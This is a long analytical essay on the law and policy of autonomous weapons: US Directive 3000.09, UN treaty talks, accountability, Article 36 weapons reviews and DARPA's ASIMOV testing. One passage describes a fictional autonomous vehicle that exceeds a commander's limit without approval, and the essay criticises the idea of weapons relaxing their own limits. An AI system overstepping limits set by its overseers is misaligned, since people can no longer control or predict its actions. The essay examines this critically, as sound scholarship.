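Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming objects under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A modified weapon needs a new review if its intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. An adapted version of the anti-ship munition would therefore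 probably need new approval before the armed forces could use it over a town.

Where a weapon is used can change how the directive classifies it. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as only semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that nothing except the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile could meet that condition against a lone warship but not in a crowded strait. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, so the directive relies heavily on crews to follow the tactics.

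Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who determines it. The Pentagon defends the wording on the grounds that no single level suits every weapon. This is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles has to fire faster than a person can think. But outsiders have little basis for saying that a particular weapon fails such a flexible standard. Allies have the same difficulty. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the competing terms but does not specify how much judgement or control a weapon needs.

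Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". They argue that building autonomous machines and then supervising their every move makes little sense, especially when an enemy can jam the link and fast decisions bring an advantage. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders set out well-bounded actions in advance, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. The commander gives the machine an intent, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the machine acts on its own within them.

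They illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to ask for guidance if a change would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but there is no signal. It takes the detour without approval because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier's life. The commander confirms the decision when the message arrives.

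That rule seems sensible for an ambulance but would be dangerous for a weapon. Suppose the radar truck drives 300 metres beyond the munition's boundary while the enemy is jamming the link. A munition that relaxed its limits to serve the commander's purpose could follow the truck to a hospital car park. Under Directive 3000.09 it would have to break off. Hepworth and colleagues present command as a model for military robots in general, including those that use force, though they insist on guardrails and do not propose this rule for a munition.

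Their proposal also requires much more from engineers. The software has to turn a commander's intent into something it can act on, and its constraints and preferences have to reflect the legal and ethical considerations that shape the commander's own decisions. These requirements make up most of the alignment problem. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to machines. The answer is "No" for mutual trust and "Yes and No" for commander's intent.

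| | What the person does | What designers must provide | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Supervises the weapon and can intervene | Clear information, a way to stop the weapon in time, predictable behaviour | On a strict reading, the weapon must not attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Decides how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Limits on time and area, understandable controls, realistic tests | The weapon may attack within its limits |
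| Meaningful human command | States the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk | Software that can interpret intent and act on it | The machine may adapt, and the fictional vehicle exceeds a limit |

The directive's rule about breaking off an attack is the most useful of these demands for weapons, because engineers can implement it and testers can check it. But it sets no maximum time or area.

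### A directive under revision

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch noticed that "shall" had become "will" throughout the requirement on human judgement, which could suggest a weaker obligation. A Pentagon official said the change only followed the department's style guide.

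A larger change may be coming or may already have happened. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than starting again. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

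Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

CSIS wants the revision to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would address a weakness in limits on individual munitions. Each of 50 munitions could have a small search area and a short timer, but if software chose all 50 areas and an officer merely accepted them, the limits would no longer reflect a person's judgement.

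Congress could fix the rules in law, so that the Pentagon could not rewrite them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, gives it more content. Systems would have to:

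- allow human supervision, with ways to intervene or terminate an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of these technologies in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

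If the requirement for ways to intervene is read strictly, a munition without a radio link would have difficulty meeting it. In that respect, the draft is closer than the directive to meaningful human control. But the committee does not oppose such weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gives an important job to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

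None of this was law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the committee in the Senate. Under the House committee's version, from 5 June, the Pentagon would have to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive, but could decide the details itself. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so the Senate committee's stricter wording may not be in the final bill.

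### What governments want from a treaty

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states adopt new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends restricting targets to military objectives by nature, keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommends that humans supervise the weapons and be able to intervene. The munition could probably satisfy most of these rules over the open sea, depending on its radio link, but not over the town.

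The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is enough, because it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, regardless of its software. American diplomats add that autonomy can make attacks more precise, so a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. That argument has some force against the proposed ban on targeting people. In Wood's command-centre example, the ban would rule out the armed drone and leave the commander with a bomb that kills more civilians. The argument is weaker against limits on time and area, because a user who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit already needs such limits to comply with existing law.

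A treaty could make that requirement explicit, but a single maximum for all weapons would make little sense when a judgement can remain valid for 90 minutes at sea and a few seconds in a town. A better rule might require users to set limits for each attack, record them and be able to justify them.

In 2018 China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria it used to define them technologically and logically implausible. The definitions in such a treaty matter because a ban that covered only implausible weapons would not require its supporters to give up any weapon they could realistically build.

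Countries debated these positions in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. All 128 parties had to agree to any decision. According to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. *The Science Diplomat* reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

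The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate". He also said that the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Red Cross has proposed a similar division, but there is no agreement on which weapons belong in each category.

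Thöni called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and a diplomat from a country that supports new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's verdict seems fair. The parties now have a deadline and have agreed to produce a text, but any one of them can still block it.

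Some observers and former officers want states to be ready to start a separate process that does not need everyone's consent. States made the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) this way. Those treaties are strict, but the United States and Russia never joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set a standard that puts pressure on states outside it, but it would not bind the states whose weapons cause the most concern.

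### Who answers for a killing that nobody intended

Suppose the officer sends the munition over the town after all, with a search area two kilometres across and a 30-minute time limit. The software mistakes a weather radar on a school roof for the enemy's radar, and the munition kills three teachers. Everyone in the chain of command, including the officer, wanted to hit the truck.

A criminal court would struggle to convict anyone. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and the officer neither meant to attack the school nor knew that the munition would. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but software cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The engineers finished their work years earlier, and the court cannot try the company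 that employed them, because it tries only human beings.

This gap worries Sparrow and many campaigners. Its size depends on how much the officer knew. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, an officer might be guilty if they launched the weapon knowing that its software often confused weather radars with military ones. National military law can also punish negligence. But if a dozen people each made a small, understandable mistake, perhaps none of them committed an offence.

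Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS similarly placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Both are right that people remain in charge, but the gap concerns criminal guilt, and being in charge of a weapon does not by itself make someone guilty of a crime when it goes wrong.

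A better reply is that ordinary weapons leave the same gap. After a US gunship's crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz for another building and attacked it, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. Autonomous weapons could still widen the gap, because more of the deaths they cause will result from errors that no individual made on the day of the attack.

The strongest case against new rules on accountability rests on state responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands. Nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind. In many ways the state is also the right party to hold responsible, because it bought the munition, had to review its legality, decided how much to test it, trained the officer and wrote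 the orders. If it had to pay for every such mistake, it would have a reason to fix the software.

But state responsibility still requires a violation. If the officer searched two kilometres of a town relying on an old map, the state probably breached its duty to take precautions. If everyone did all that was feasible and the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, many lawyers would say that no one broke the law, and the state would owe nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing this part of the gap with "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof that anyone was at fault. States that resist a binding treaty seem unlikely to accept this liability.

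Even where there is a violation, the teachers' families may find that no court can hear their claim. Foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, and international courts need the state's consent. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The case ended in 1996 with a settlement that included 61.8 million dollars for the victims' families, and the United States did not admit legal liability. Compensation also can't do everything a criminal trial does, because taxpayers fund it and a careless officer may keep the same job.

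State responsibility therefore covers more of these killings than individual criminal law does, but not all of them, and families can seldom enforce it. Recorded limits would help with both kinds of case. Investigators may never find out what an officer foresaw, but they can ask whether it was reasonable to let the munition search that area for 30 minutes when the last video was already ten minutes old. The records of target selection that the Senate committee proposed would let them compare the limits the officer set with what the munition did.

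Meaningful human command would make such an inquiry harder. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to depend on controls and norms shared across a team, rather than on one person's ability to stop the machine. That fits state responsibility reasonably well but fits criminal law badly, because courts convict individuals. In their story, the commander approves the detour only after the vehicle has started it. If the vehicle had run over a child before the approval, the log would show that the commander had set a limit and the vehicle had exceeded it. Investigators would then have to examine the conduct of the people who designed and certified software that could relax its own limits.

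## Legal review before a weapon is used

Lawyers are among the people who certify a weapon's software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". No other international rule clearly requires governments to examine what an autonomous weapon does before they use it.

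### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 binds the governments that have joined the Protocol, but not weapons manufacturers. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) explains that a company that designs an armed drone independently of any government has no duty to review it, but a government that wants to buy the drone has that duty.

A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state concerned. Van Hoofstat explains on an ICRC blog that in Belgium the duty also covers an old weapon whose function changes, for instance through an added accessory. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), Britain reviews weapons that an ally has already reviewed, because the ally may have joined different treaties or interpret the same ones differently.

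Taken literally, the answer to Article 36's question is yes for almost every weapon, because the law prohibits some uses of even an ordinary rifle, such as shooting prisoners. Reviewers therefore consider how armed forces would normally use the weapon. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries conduct their reviews, based on the countries' own answers to a questionnaire. A few weapons fail outright because a treaty bans them, but many pass with conditions. In the Netherlands, reviewers have approved very few weapons without conditions.

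Article 36 also concerns only the use of weapons. Sari and Evans point out that it does not stop a state from developing or owning a weapon it could never lawfully use, though another treaty may.

During the negotiations in the 1970s, some governments wanted an international body to assess new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that the idea won little support, even though experts were already discussing "the automation of the battlefield". Each state therefore reviews its own weapons by whatever method it chooses.

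Nobody has a complete count of the states that legally review new weapons. More than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, but Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that only a "very limited number" were known to have a formal review procedure. Britain held a forum on these reviews in 2015, and fourteen states took part. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland still found little state practice and no standard methods. According to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*, the Australian Defence Force has since tried to improve this by holding a meeting in Sydney in March 2023, where experts refined a set of principles for reviewing autonomous weapons.

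### A review from start to finish

Suppose the British army wants to buy the radar-hunting munition from the earlier examples. Military lawyers review it three times: when the ministry commits money to developing the capability, when it commits to buying a particular model, and when the finished munition enters service. One lawyer follows the project throughout. The project team has to hand over all relevant documents, including the results of live firing and computer modelling, as soon as they are available.

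Other countries' procedures show more clearly what those documents contain and how lawyers use them. Germany requires a full technical description that covers the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks. Norwegian reviewers check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, and then whether the weapon would break a general rule, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate attacks. They also consider whether its use needs restrictions.

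The British lawyer then drafts an opinion that lists the evidence in footnotes. The project team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer reviews the opinion and signs it too. The opinion on the munition might conclude that it is lawful to use in open country, for up to 30 minutes at a time, after a search for civilian radars in the area. These conditions protect people only if they reach the officer who launches the munition. The Dutch put them in operating instructions or in orders from the chief of defence, which bind the whole armed forces.

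Governments give legal reviews different weight. In New Zealand, a weapon that fails its review may not enter service. In Belgium and Norway, the reviewers only advise, though their superiors usually follow the advice or take it very seriously. Sweden has an independent body that reviews two or three weapons a year, but it cannot stop a purchase.

The United States is not party to the Protocol but has had a policy of reviewing weapons since 1974. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, an authorised lawyer asks whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class the law specifically bans. If the weapon passes, the lawyer looks for legal restrictions on how forces may use that type of weapon. The lawyer can recommend training or rules of engagement but cannot impose them alone.

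The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own regulations for these reviews. As of 2017, the Navy's and the Air Force's definitions of a weapon left out aircraft that launch weapons. That made sense when the aircraft only carried the missile, but the software that chooses the target may now run on the aircraft. A reviewer could treat that software as part of the weapon, though the definitions did not make this obvious. Directive 3000.09 also requires policy approval for some autonomous weapons, separate from the legal review.

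### What autonomy adds

A lawyer who reviews a rifle assesses the weapon itself, asking whether its bullet causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it. Whether the soldier shoots at the right person is a separate matter, which depends on training, orders and the circumstances at the time. The Pentagon's reviewers likewise generally do not treat targeting issues as decisive, because they often cannot know whether an attack will be lawful until they know the facts of the operation.

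The munition's software does part of what the soldier does with a rifle. The officer still judges the area and the time limit, but the software determines whether a signal comes from an enemy radar. Its designers decided how it would do this long before the operation, so the review has to cover the munition's behaviour as well as its warhead.

Dutch legal reviewers do not usually consider reliability, because the officials who buy the weapon check it separately. This old division of labour is unsafe for weapons that select their own targets. Reliability becomes a legal question for them because an unreliable target classifier endangers civilians, whereas an unreliable rifle mostly endangers the soldier holding it. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, notes that international humanitarian law has no express rule that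 weapons must be reliable or that soldiers must understand how they work. A soldier need not know the physics of a bullet's flight, but users cannot take precautions against effects they cannot anticipate.

For the munition, the lawyer would need answers from the engineers to questions like these:

| Legal question | What engineers need to supply |
|---|---|
| Can its user direct it at a military objective? | How often it attacks the wrong object, in the places where the army will use it and with civilian lookalikes present |
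| What happens when the software is unsure? | The certainty threshold, who chose it, and what the munition does below it |
| Can it spare people who surrender? | Which signs the sensors detect, and how late in the dive it can break off |
| Can its user limit its effects? | How it behaves when jammed or damaged, and how a person can stop it |
| Will these answers still be true next year? | Which parts of the software can change, and who can change them |

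Even with complete answers, the lawyer must still decide how well the weapon has to perform. Courts and armies describe the certainty an attacker needs in phrases such as "reasonable belief" or "reasonable certainty". Sari and Evans observe that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Some lawyers suggest requiring a machine to do at least as well as a trained operator. This is sensible, but it would first require measuring how often trained operators make mistakes in the same conditions.

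A review against IHL will also miss some serious faults. Liivoja points out that no rule of IHL protects soldiers from their own side's fire, so a weapon that tended to attack friendly troops would not fail the review for that reason.

Software that only recommends targets may not be reviewed at all. Sari and Evans argue that it is not a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, if a commander makes the decision. They would treat it as a method only if other weapons struck its recommended targets with no decision in between. British policy seems broader, since the ministry's 2016 document lists "software used for processing target data" among the things that need review. The broader view is better, because a long list of hastily approved targets can do more harm than any single munition. The Lieber Institute article recommends a "functional approach", in which reviewers ask what each function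 of a system does and whether international law regulates it, instead of arguing over labels. For the munition, they might spend little time on the engine and a great deal on the target profile.

### Why the end of development is too late

Engineers make legally important choices long before they have a weapon to test. In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model on 200,000 pictures and labels every pickup truck near a front line "military vehicle". Three years later, a government lawyer finds that the software can't distinguish a soldier's pickup from a farmer's, so the company has to relabel the pictures, retrain the model and repeat the trials. A lawyer who saw the labelling instructions in the first month could have raised the problem in an afternoon.

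In *Combat Code Compliance*, Afina (2024) makes the general case for bringing the law into these earlier stages. She treats data as a key point for intervention because it shapes what a model does, and she examines its quality, diversity and quantity. She also considers proxy data, which stands in for something hard to observe, such as a man's movements used to infer membership of an armed group. For the design stage, she asks whether developers may lawfully build machine learning for attacks on people at all. She argues for repeated reviews because a single review of a finished product is poorly suited to software that changes.

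Sari and Evans show why this is difficult in Britain. The ministry's reviews begin when it commits money to a capability, which works reasonably well when the ministry starts the project. But companies increasingly develop military AI with private investment and offer the government a finished product. Anduril, for example, says it doesn't wait for customers to say what they need. By the time a lawyer sees such a product, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign, restrictions that make the product much less useful, and abandoning it. If the armed forces need it urgently, officials will also be tempted to interpret the law too loosely so that they can approve it.

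Sari and Evans discuss a fictional decision-support system from a set of cards that British government scientists developed to teach AI ethics. A commander orders a strike that the system recommended, but its data on civilian movements are flawed and the strike causes excessive harm. According to the cards, the commander might have reconsidered if the system had shown the limits of its data. Sari and Evans agree that designers should build in such warnings, but insist that a commander who relied on the system without understanding its reasoning would still have broken the law.

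British suppliers get little help with such questions. The law and ethics section of the ministry's main directive on military AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones, and the directive tells developers to obtain their own legal advice. Most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyers on staff. Sari and Evans argue that companies could not settle the question even with lawyers, because the government has to say how Britain interprets its obligations. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires of particular uses, tell industry, and give its weapons lawyers the staff and authority to advise companies early. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, similarly recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers.

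In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that making weapons "lawful by design" could lead states to rely too much on industry. Dutch practice offers some protection against this because reviewers use manufacturers' technical data but never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful.

Another drawback of early advice is that a lawyer who has helped shape a weapon for three years may find it hard to reject. The British requirement for a second signature helps, especially if the second lawyer has not worked on the project. Early advice still seems worth the risk, because it can catch a bad label in the first month.

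### An update that should trigger a new review

A weapon's software usually changes after the weapon enters service, and somebody has to decide when the changed weapon needs a new review. Suppose an army has approval for a loitering munition that attacks military trucks. The enemy starts hiding its trucks under branches and tarpaulins, so the manufacturer trains the recognition software on new pictures. The warhead, the airframe and the list of permitted targets stay the same. The manufacturer calls the update a performance improvement, which is true in one sense.

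These invented figures are for a road with 50 military trucks and 950 civilian ones:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks flagged | 60% (30 trucks) | 85% (about 43 trucks) |
| Civilian trucks flagged | 0.5% (about 5 trucks) | 2% (19 trucks) |
| Civilian share of all flagged trucks | about one in seven | nearly one in three |

The new software finds many more enemy trucks, but it also flags four times as many civilian ones, perhaps because a farm truck loaded with hay looks like an army truck under branches. The lawyers approved a weapon with a much lower error rate, so their opinion no longer describes the weapon the army has. They might now reject the update, ask for a higher threshold, or restrict the munition to roads closed to civilians.

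Whether the update requires a new review depends on the country. Britain reviews any change in a system's "use or capability", and Switzerland reviews modifications that alter a weapon's performance or intended use. Both tests clearly cover this update. Belgium reviews modifications that alter a weapon's function, and it is less clear that this test applies, because the munition's function is still to destroy military trucks. A test based on performance is safer for software, since new model weights can change whom a weapon kills without changing its purpose.

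Some updates need less attention. If engineers only improve the munition's battery management, British lawyers could record a "non-review", a short note that explains why no review is necessary. Even unchanged software may need a new review if the army uses it somewhere else, because British policy covers novel uses of existing equipment.

Speed is a bigger difficulty, because an army at war may update its recognition software every week. Britain lets lawyers give urgent advice orally and write it up later, but they won't know that an update has quadrupled the error rate unless somebody has measured it. The army's lawyers could agree in advance on maximum error rates for specified conditions, and individually review only the updates that exceed them. This would avoid delaying routine updates, as long as the trials resembled the places where soldiers were using the weapon.

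### Weapons that go on learning

In the truck example, engineers changed the software and could wait for a lawyer to review it before they released it. But some future weapons may change their own behaviour during operations. Lundgren and Wood doubt anyone could test these self-modifying weapons well enough.

Many lawyers and engineers have proposed repeated reviews in the field as a solution. Reviewers would approve the weapon in its initial state for a limited range of uses. Developers would then monitor it and report changes so reviewers could assess it again. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi supported a version of this in 2021.

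The legal objection is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use. If a drone learns something on Monday, uses it on Tuesday and undergoes review on Friday, it has spent most of the week attacking in ways that no lawyer has examined. Repeated reviews can meet this objection only if each one looks ahead. Let *L* be the set of behaviours that reviewers have examined and found lawful, and let *B*(*t*) be the set of behaviours that the weapon could reasonably have learned by a time *t* after the review. The next review has to take place while

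*B*(*t*) ⊆ *L*

still holds, meaning that everything the weapon might have learned is something the reviewers have already accepted. The faster and more freely a weapon learns, the sooner this stops being true.

If a reusable armed drone learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving truck, it has found a better way to hit the same targets, and it does not need another review if the risk to civilians is no higher. It might also learn that trucks are easier to hit at junctions, where they slow down. Its goal is still the same, but people cross the road at junctions, so this raises a question about precautions that nobody considered. Designers should therefore limit what a weapon can learn according to the legal risk. They might let the drone adjust its aim but not its target profile, its certainty threshold or its minimum distance from people. A monthly review might be enough for that drone, but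 no practical interval would be short enough if it could revise its own criteria for identifying a combatant.

William Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, accepts learning that makes a weapon better at recognising civilians but rejects learning that loosens limits that are based on the law. The rule is good but hard to apply to a neural network, because the software might get better at recognising civilians on foot and worse at recognising those on motorcycles. An average score would hide the second change.

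If 200 drones learn separately, an army may soon have 200 slightly different weapons to review, some of them near the front. It could instead collect their data at a base, train one new model, test it and send the same version to every drone. This is slower, but reviewers can examine the new model before anyone uses it, as they would any ordinary update. Lundgren and Wood's doubts seem too strong for a drone that can only adjust its aim, but the slower method is much easier to defend for anything that affects the choice of target.

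### Secret reviews by the weapon's own buyer

Critics of weapons reviews, such as Dienelt (2018) in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, object that governments judge their own weapons in private. In most of the countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, the reviewers work for the defence ministry that wants the weapon. American records are classified, and Dutch records are available only to officials who need to see them. Outsiders would learn little even from a count of rejected weapons, because Dutch reviewers warn the service concerned when an opinion is going to be negative, and the service can then withdraw its request.

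Governments have good reason to keep some of this secret. A review of the radar-hunting munition would list the signals it misses and the conditions in which it fails, and an enemy could use that list to defeat it. In reply to the critics, the Lieber Institute article argues that states can be open about how they conduct reviews even if they keep the results secret. Governments also have an interest in reviewing weapons honestly, since an unlawful weapon can expose their soldiers to prosecution and waste a great deal of money. Sanders and Copeland argue that proper reviews can keep inherently unlawful autonomous weapons out of use and restrict others to circumstances where they can predictably comply with the law.

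This reply is only partly convincing. A published procedure shows that a state has lawyers and asks them the right questions, but not that it follows their advice. States could also publish, without helping an enemy, how many weapons they reviewed each year, how many they approved with conditions, and what kinds of software change lead to a new review. Sweden's reviewers already report to their government every year, and Swedish law lets the public request documents that are not classified.

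Allies can also check one another. The Dutch may rely on a foreign government's assessment if that government is willing to substantiate it, so a state that wants to export a weapon has a reason to keep good evidence. None of this helps with states that conduct no reviews. The Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* recounts that in the UN talks the ICRC has supported legal reviews but stressed how difficult autonomous weapons make them, and has concentrated on promoting new prohibitions and limits. A treaty with specific limits would give national reviewers a firmer standard than "reasonable certainty", but each government would still review its own weapons.

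## Testing whether a weapon complies with the law

A lawyer reviewing the radar-hunting munition needs test results that show how often it attacks the wrong thing. Engineers can test a shell's accuracy by measuring how far it lands from its aiming point, but to test whether a weapon complies with the law, they also have to know what the law required in each trial.

A compliance test needs scenarios, a correct answer for each one, a way to see how the software reached its decision, and a pass mark. Testers can buy or build the simulators that generate scenarios. The other three are harder to meet because they depend on legal judgements or on access that manufacturers may not want to give.

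### Scenarios and correct answers

Testers first have to choose how often each situation appears in the trials. If they copy real life, most trials will show an empty road. If they use mostly hard cases, such as soldiers surrendering in smoke, they will learn more from each trial, but the overall error rate will not match the rate an army should expect in the field. They probably need both kinds of test, with the results reported separately.

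Testers usually know the correct answer for distinction because they built the scene and, for example, put a broom in a man's hands. Nobody has a set of correct answers for proportionality. In the survey by De Wijze and colleagues, even specialists did not come close to agreeing on how much civilian harm a given target could justify.

Testers could use only clear cases, such as killing 40 civilians to destroy one supply truck. Drinkall's simulated wars worked roughly this way, since they counted strikes on targets like hospitals and refugee camps. But a weapon can get every clear case right and still behave badly in disputed ones. Testers could also have a panel of lawyers decide each case by majority vote. If the panel split six to four on every case, a weapon that always followed the majority would score 100%, even though four of the ten lawyers disagreed with each decision.

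A more promising method is to change one fact at a time and check which way the decision moves. If a weapon holds fire with ten civilians near the target but attacks with twenty, all else being equal, it has made a mistake, however civilian harm should be weighed against military advantage. This test requires agreement only on the direction, and the specialists did agree on that. It would catch erratic software but not software that is consistently too permissive. The table in Arkin's governor would pass because more damage never turns a forbidden attack into a permitted one, even though the table sets no upper limit on damage for the most important targets.

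### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

The largest public effort to build such tests is ASIMOV, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for a programme of two 12-month phases. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven research teams, led by CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Their job is to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous system performs in it. They do not build weapons or the software that runs them.

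A test needs both measurements because a result means little without knowing how hard the test was. A drone that harms nobody in an empty desert, for example, has not shown much. DARPA wants the results to resemble the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is, and calls its version *autonomy readiness levels*.

The levels are based on the Pentagon's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these describe the people who make a weapon more than the weapon. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Testers cannot establish that by watching a simulated drone, so they also need the developers' records.

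DARPA asks for *test ports* so that testers can see how a system reaches its decisions. These are points where testers can read the information inside the software as well as its final output. Suppose the munition holds fire when a radar truck stops beside a hospital. It may have recognised the hospital or mistaken the truck for a tree. Testers who saw only the decision would mark it correct either way. A test port could show how the software classified the truck, how much civilian harm it forecast and which rule blocked the attack.

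Manufacturers have to build the ports in, and some will regard the information as a trade secret. For the early tests, DARPA avoided this problem by requiring open-source or otherwise fully inspectable software. Ports also reveal more about some kinds of software than others. In a governor made of explicit rules, testers can read the rule that decided the case, but in a neural network they may find only that a number called "surrender" was 0.1, without learning why.

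DARPA wants to measure how a system reasons about a scene separately from how well it recognises objects. This helps engineers find faults, but a munition that reasons correctly about objects it has misidentified can still kill civilians, so someone also has to test the whole weapon.

### A repeatable score can be wrong

DARPA judges the teams' benchmarks by three metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | DARPA's example | Phase one target | Phase two target |
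|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of scenarios that the benchmark can measure | 800 of 1,000 scenarios, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | The share of slightly different variants that get the same score | 30 of 50 variants, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the team can cut the number of inputs | 100 inputs cut to 40, or 2.5 | None | Not yet set |

The variants in the repeatability example might lack one test port, or use simulated radar instead of a simulated infrared camera. If such small changes alter a drone's score, the score depends too much on details of the test.

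A repeatable measurement can still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low. DARPA defines repeatability in two ways without distinguishing them. Its worked example counts variants that return the *same* score, while its formal definition counts trials that return the *correct* level. Coverage is similarly ambiguous, because the example counts scenarios that the benchmark measures "correctly, or without outputting an error". On the looser readings, a benchmark that gave every weapon the top level in every scenario would get 100% for both coverage and repeatability. The stricter readings require someone to know the correct level already, which is again the problem of the missing answer key.

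Testers can check validity in other ways. They could take a drone that behaves well, secretly program it to ignore raised hands, and see whether its score falls. They could also ask lawyers who have not seen the benchmark to rank scenarios by difficulty, and compare the rankings. DARPA planned to collect field data in the second phase, but mainly to compare simulated sensor data with real data, and a close match would not show that the readiness levels are valid.

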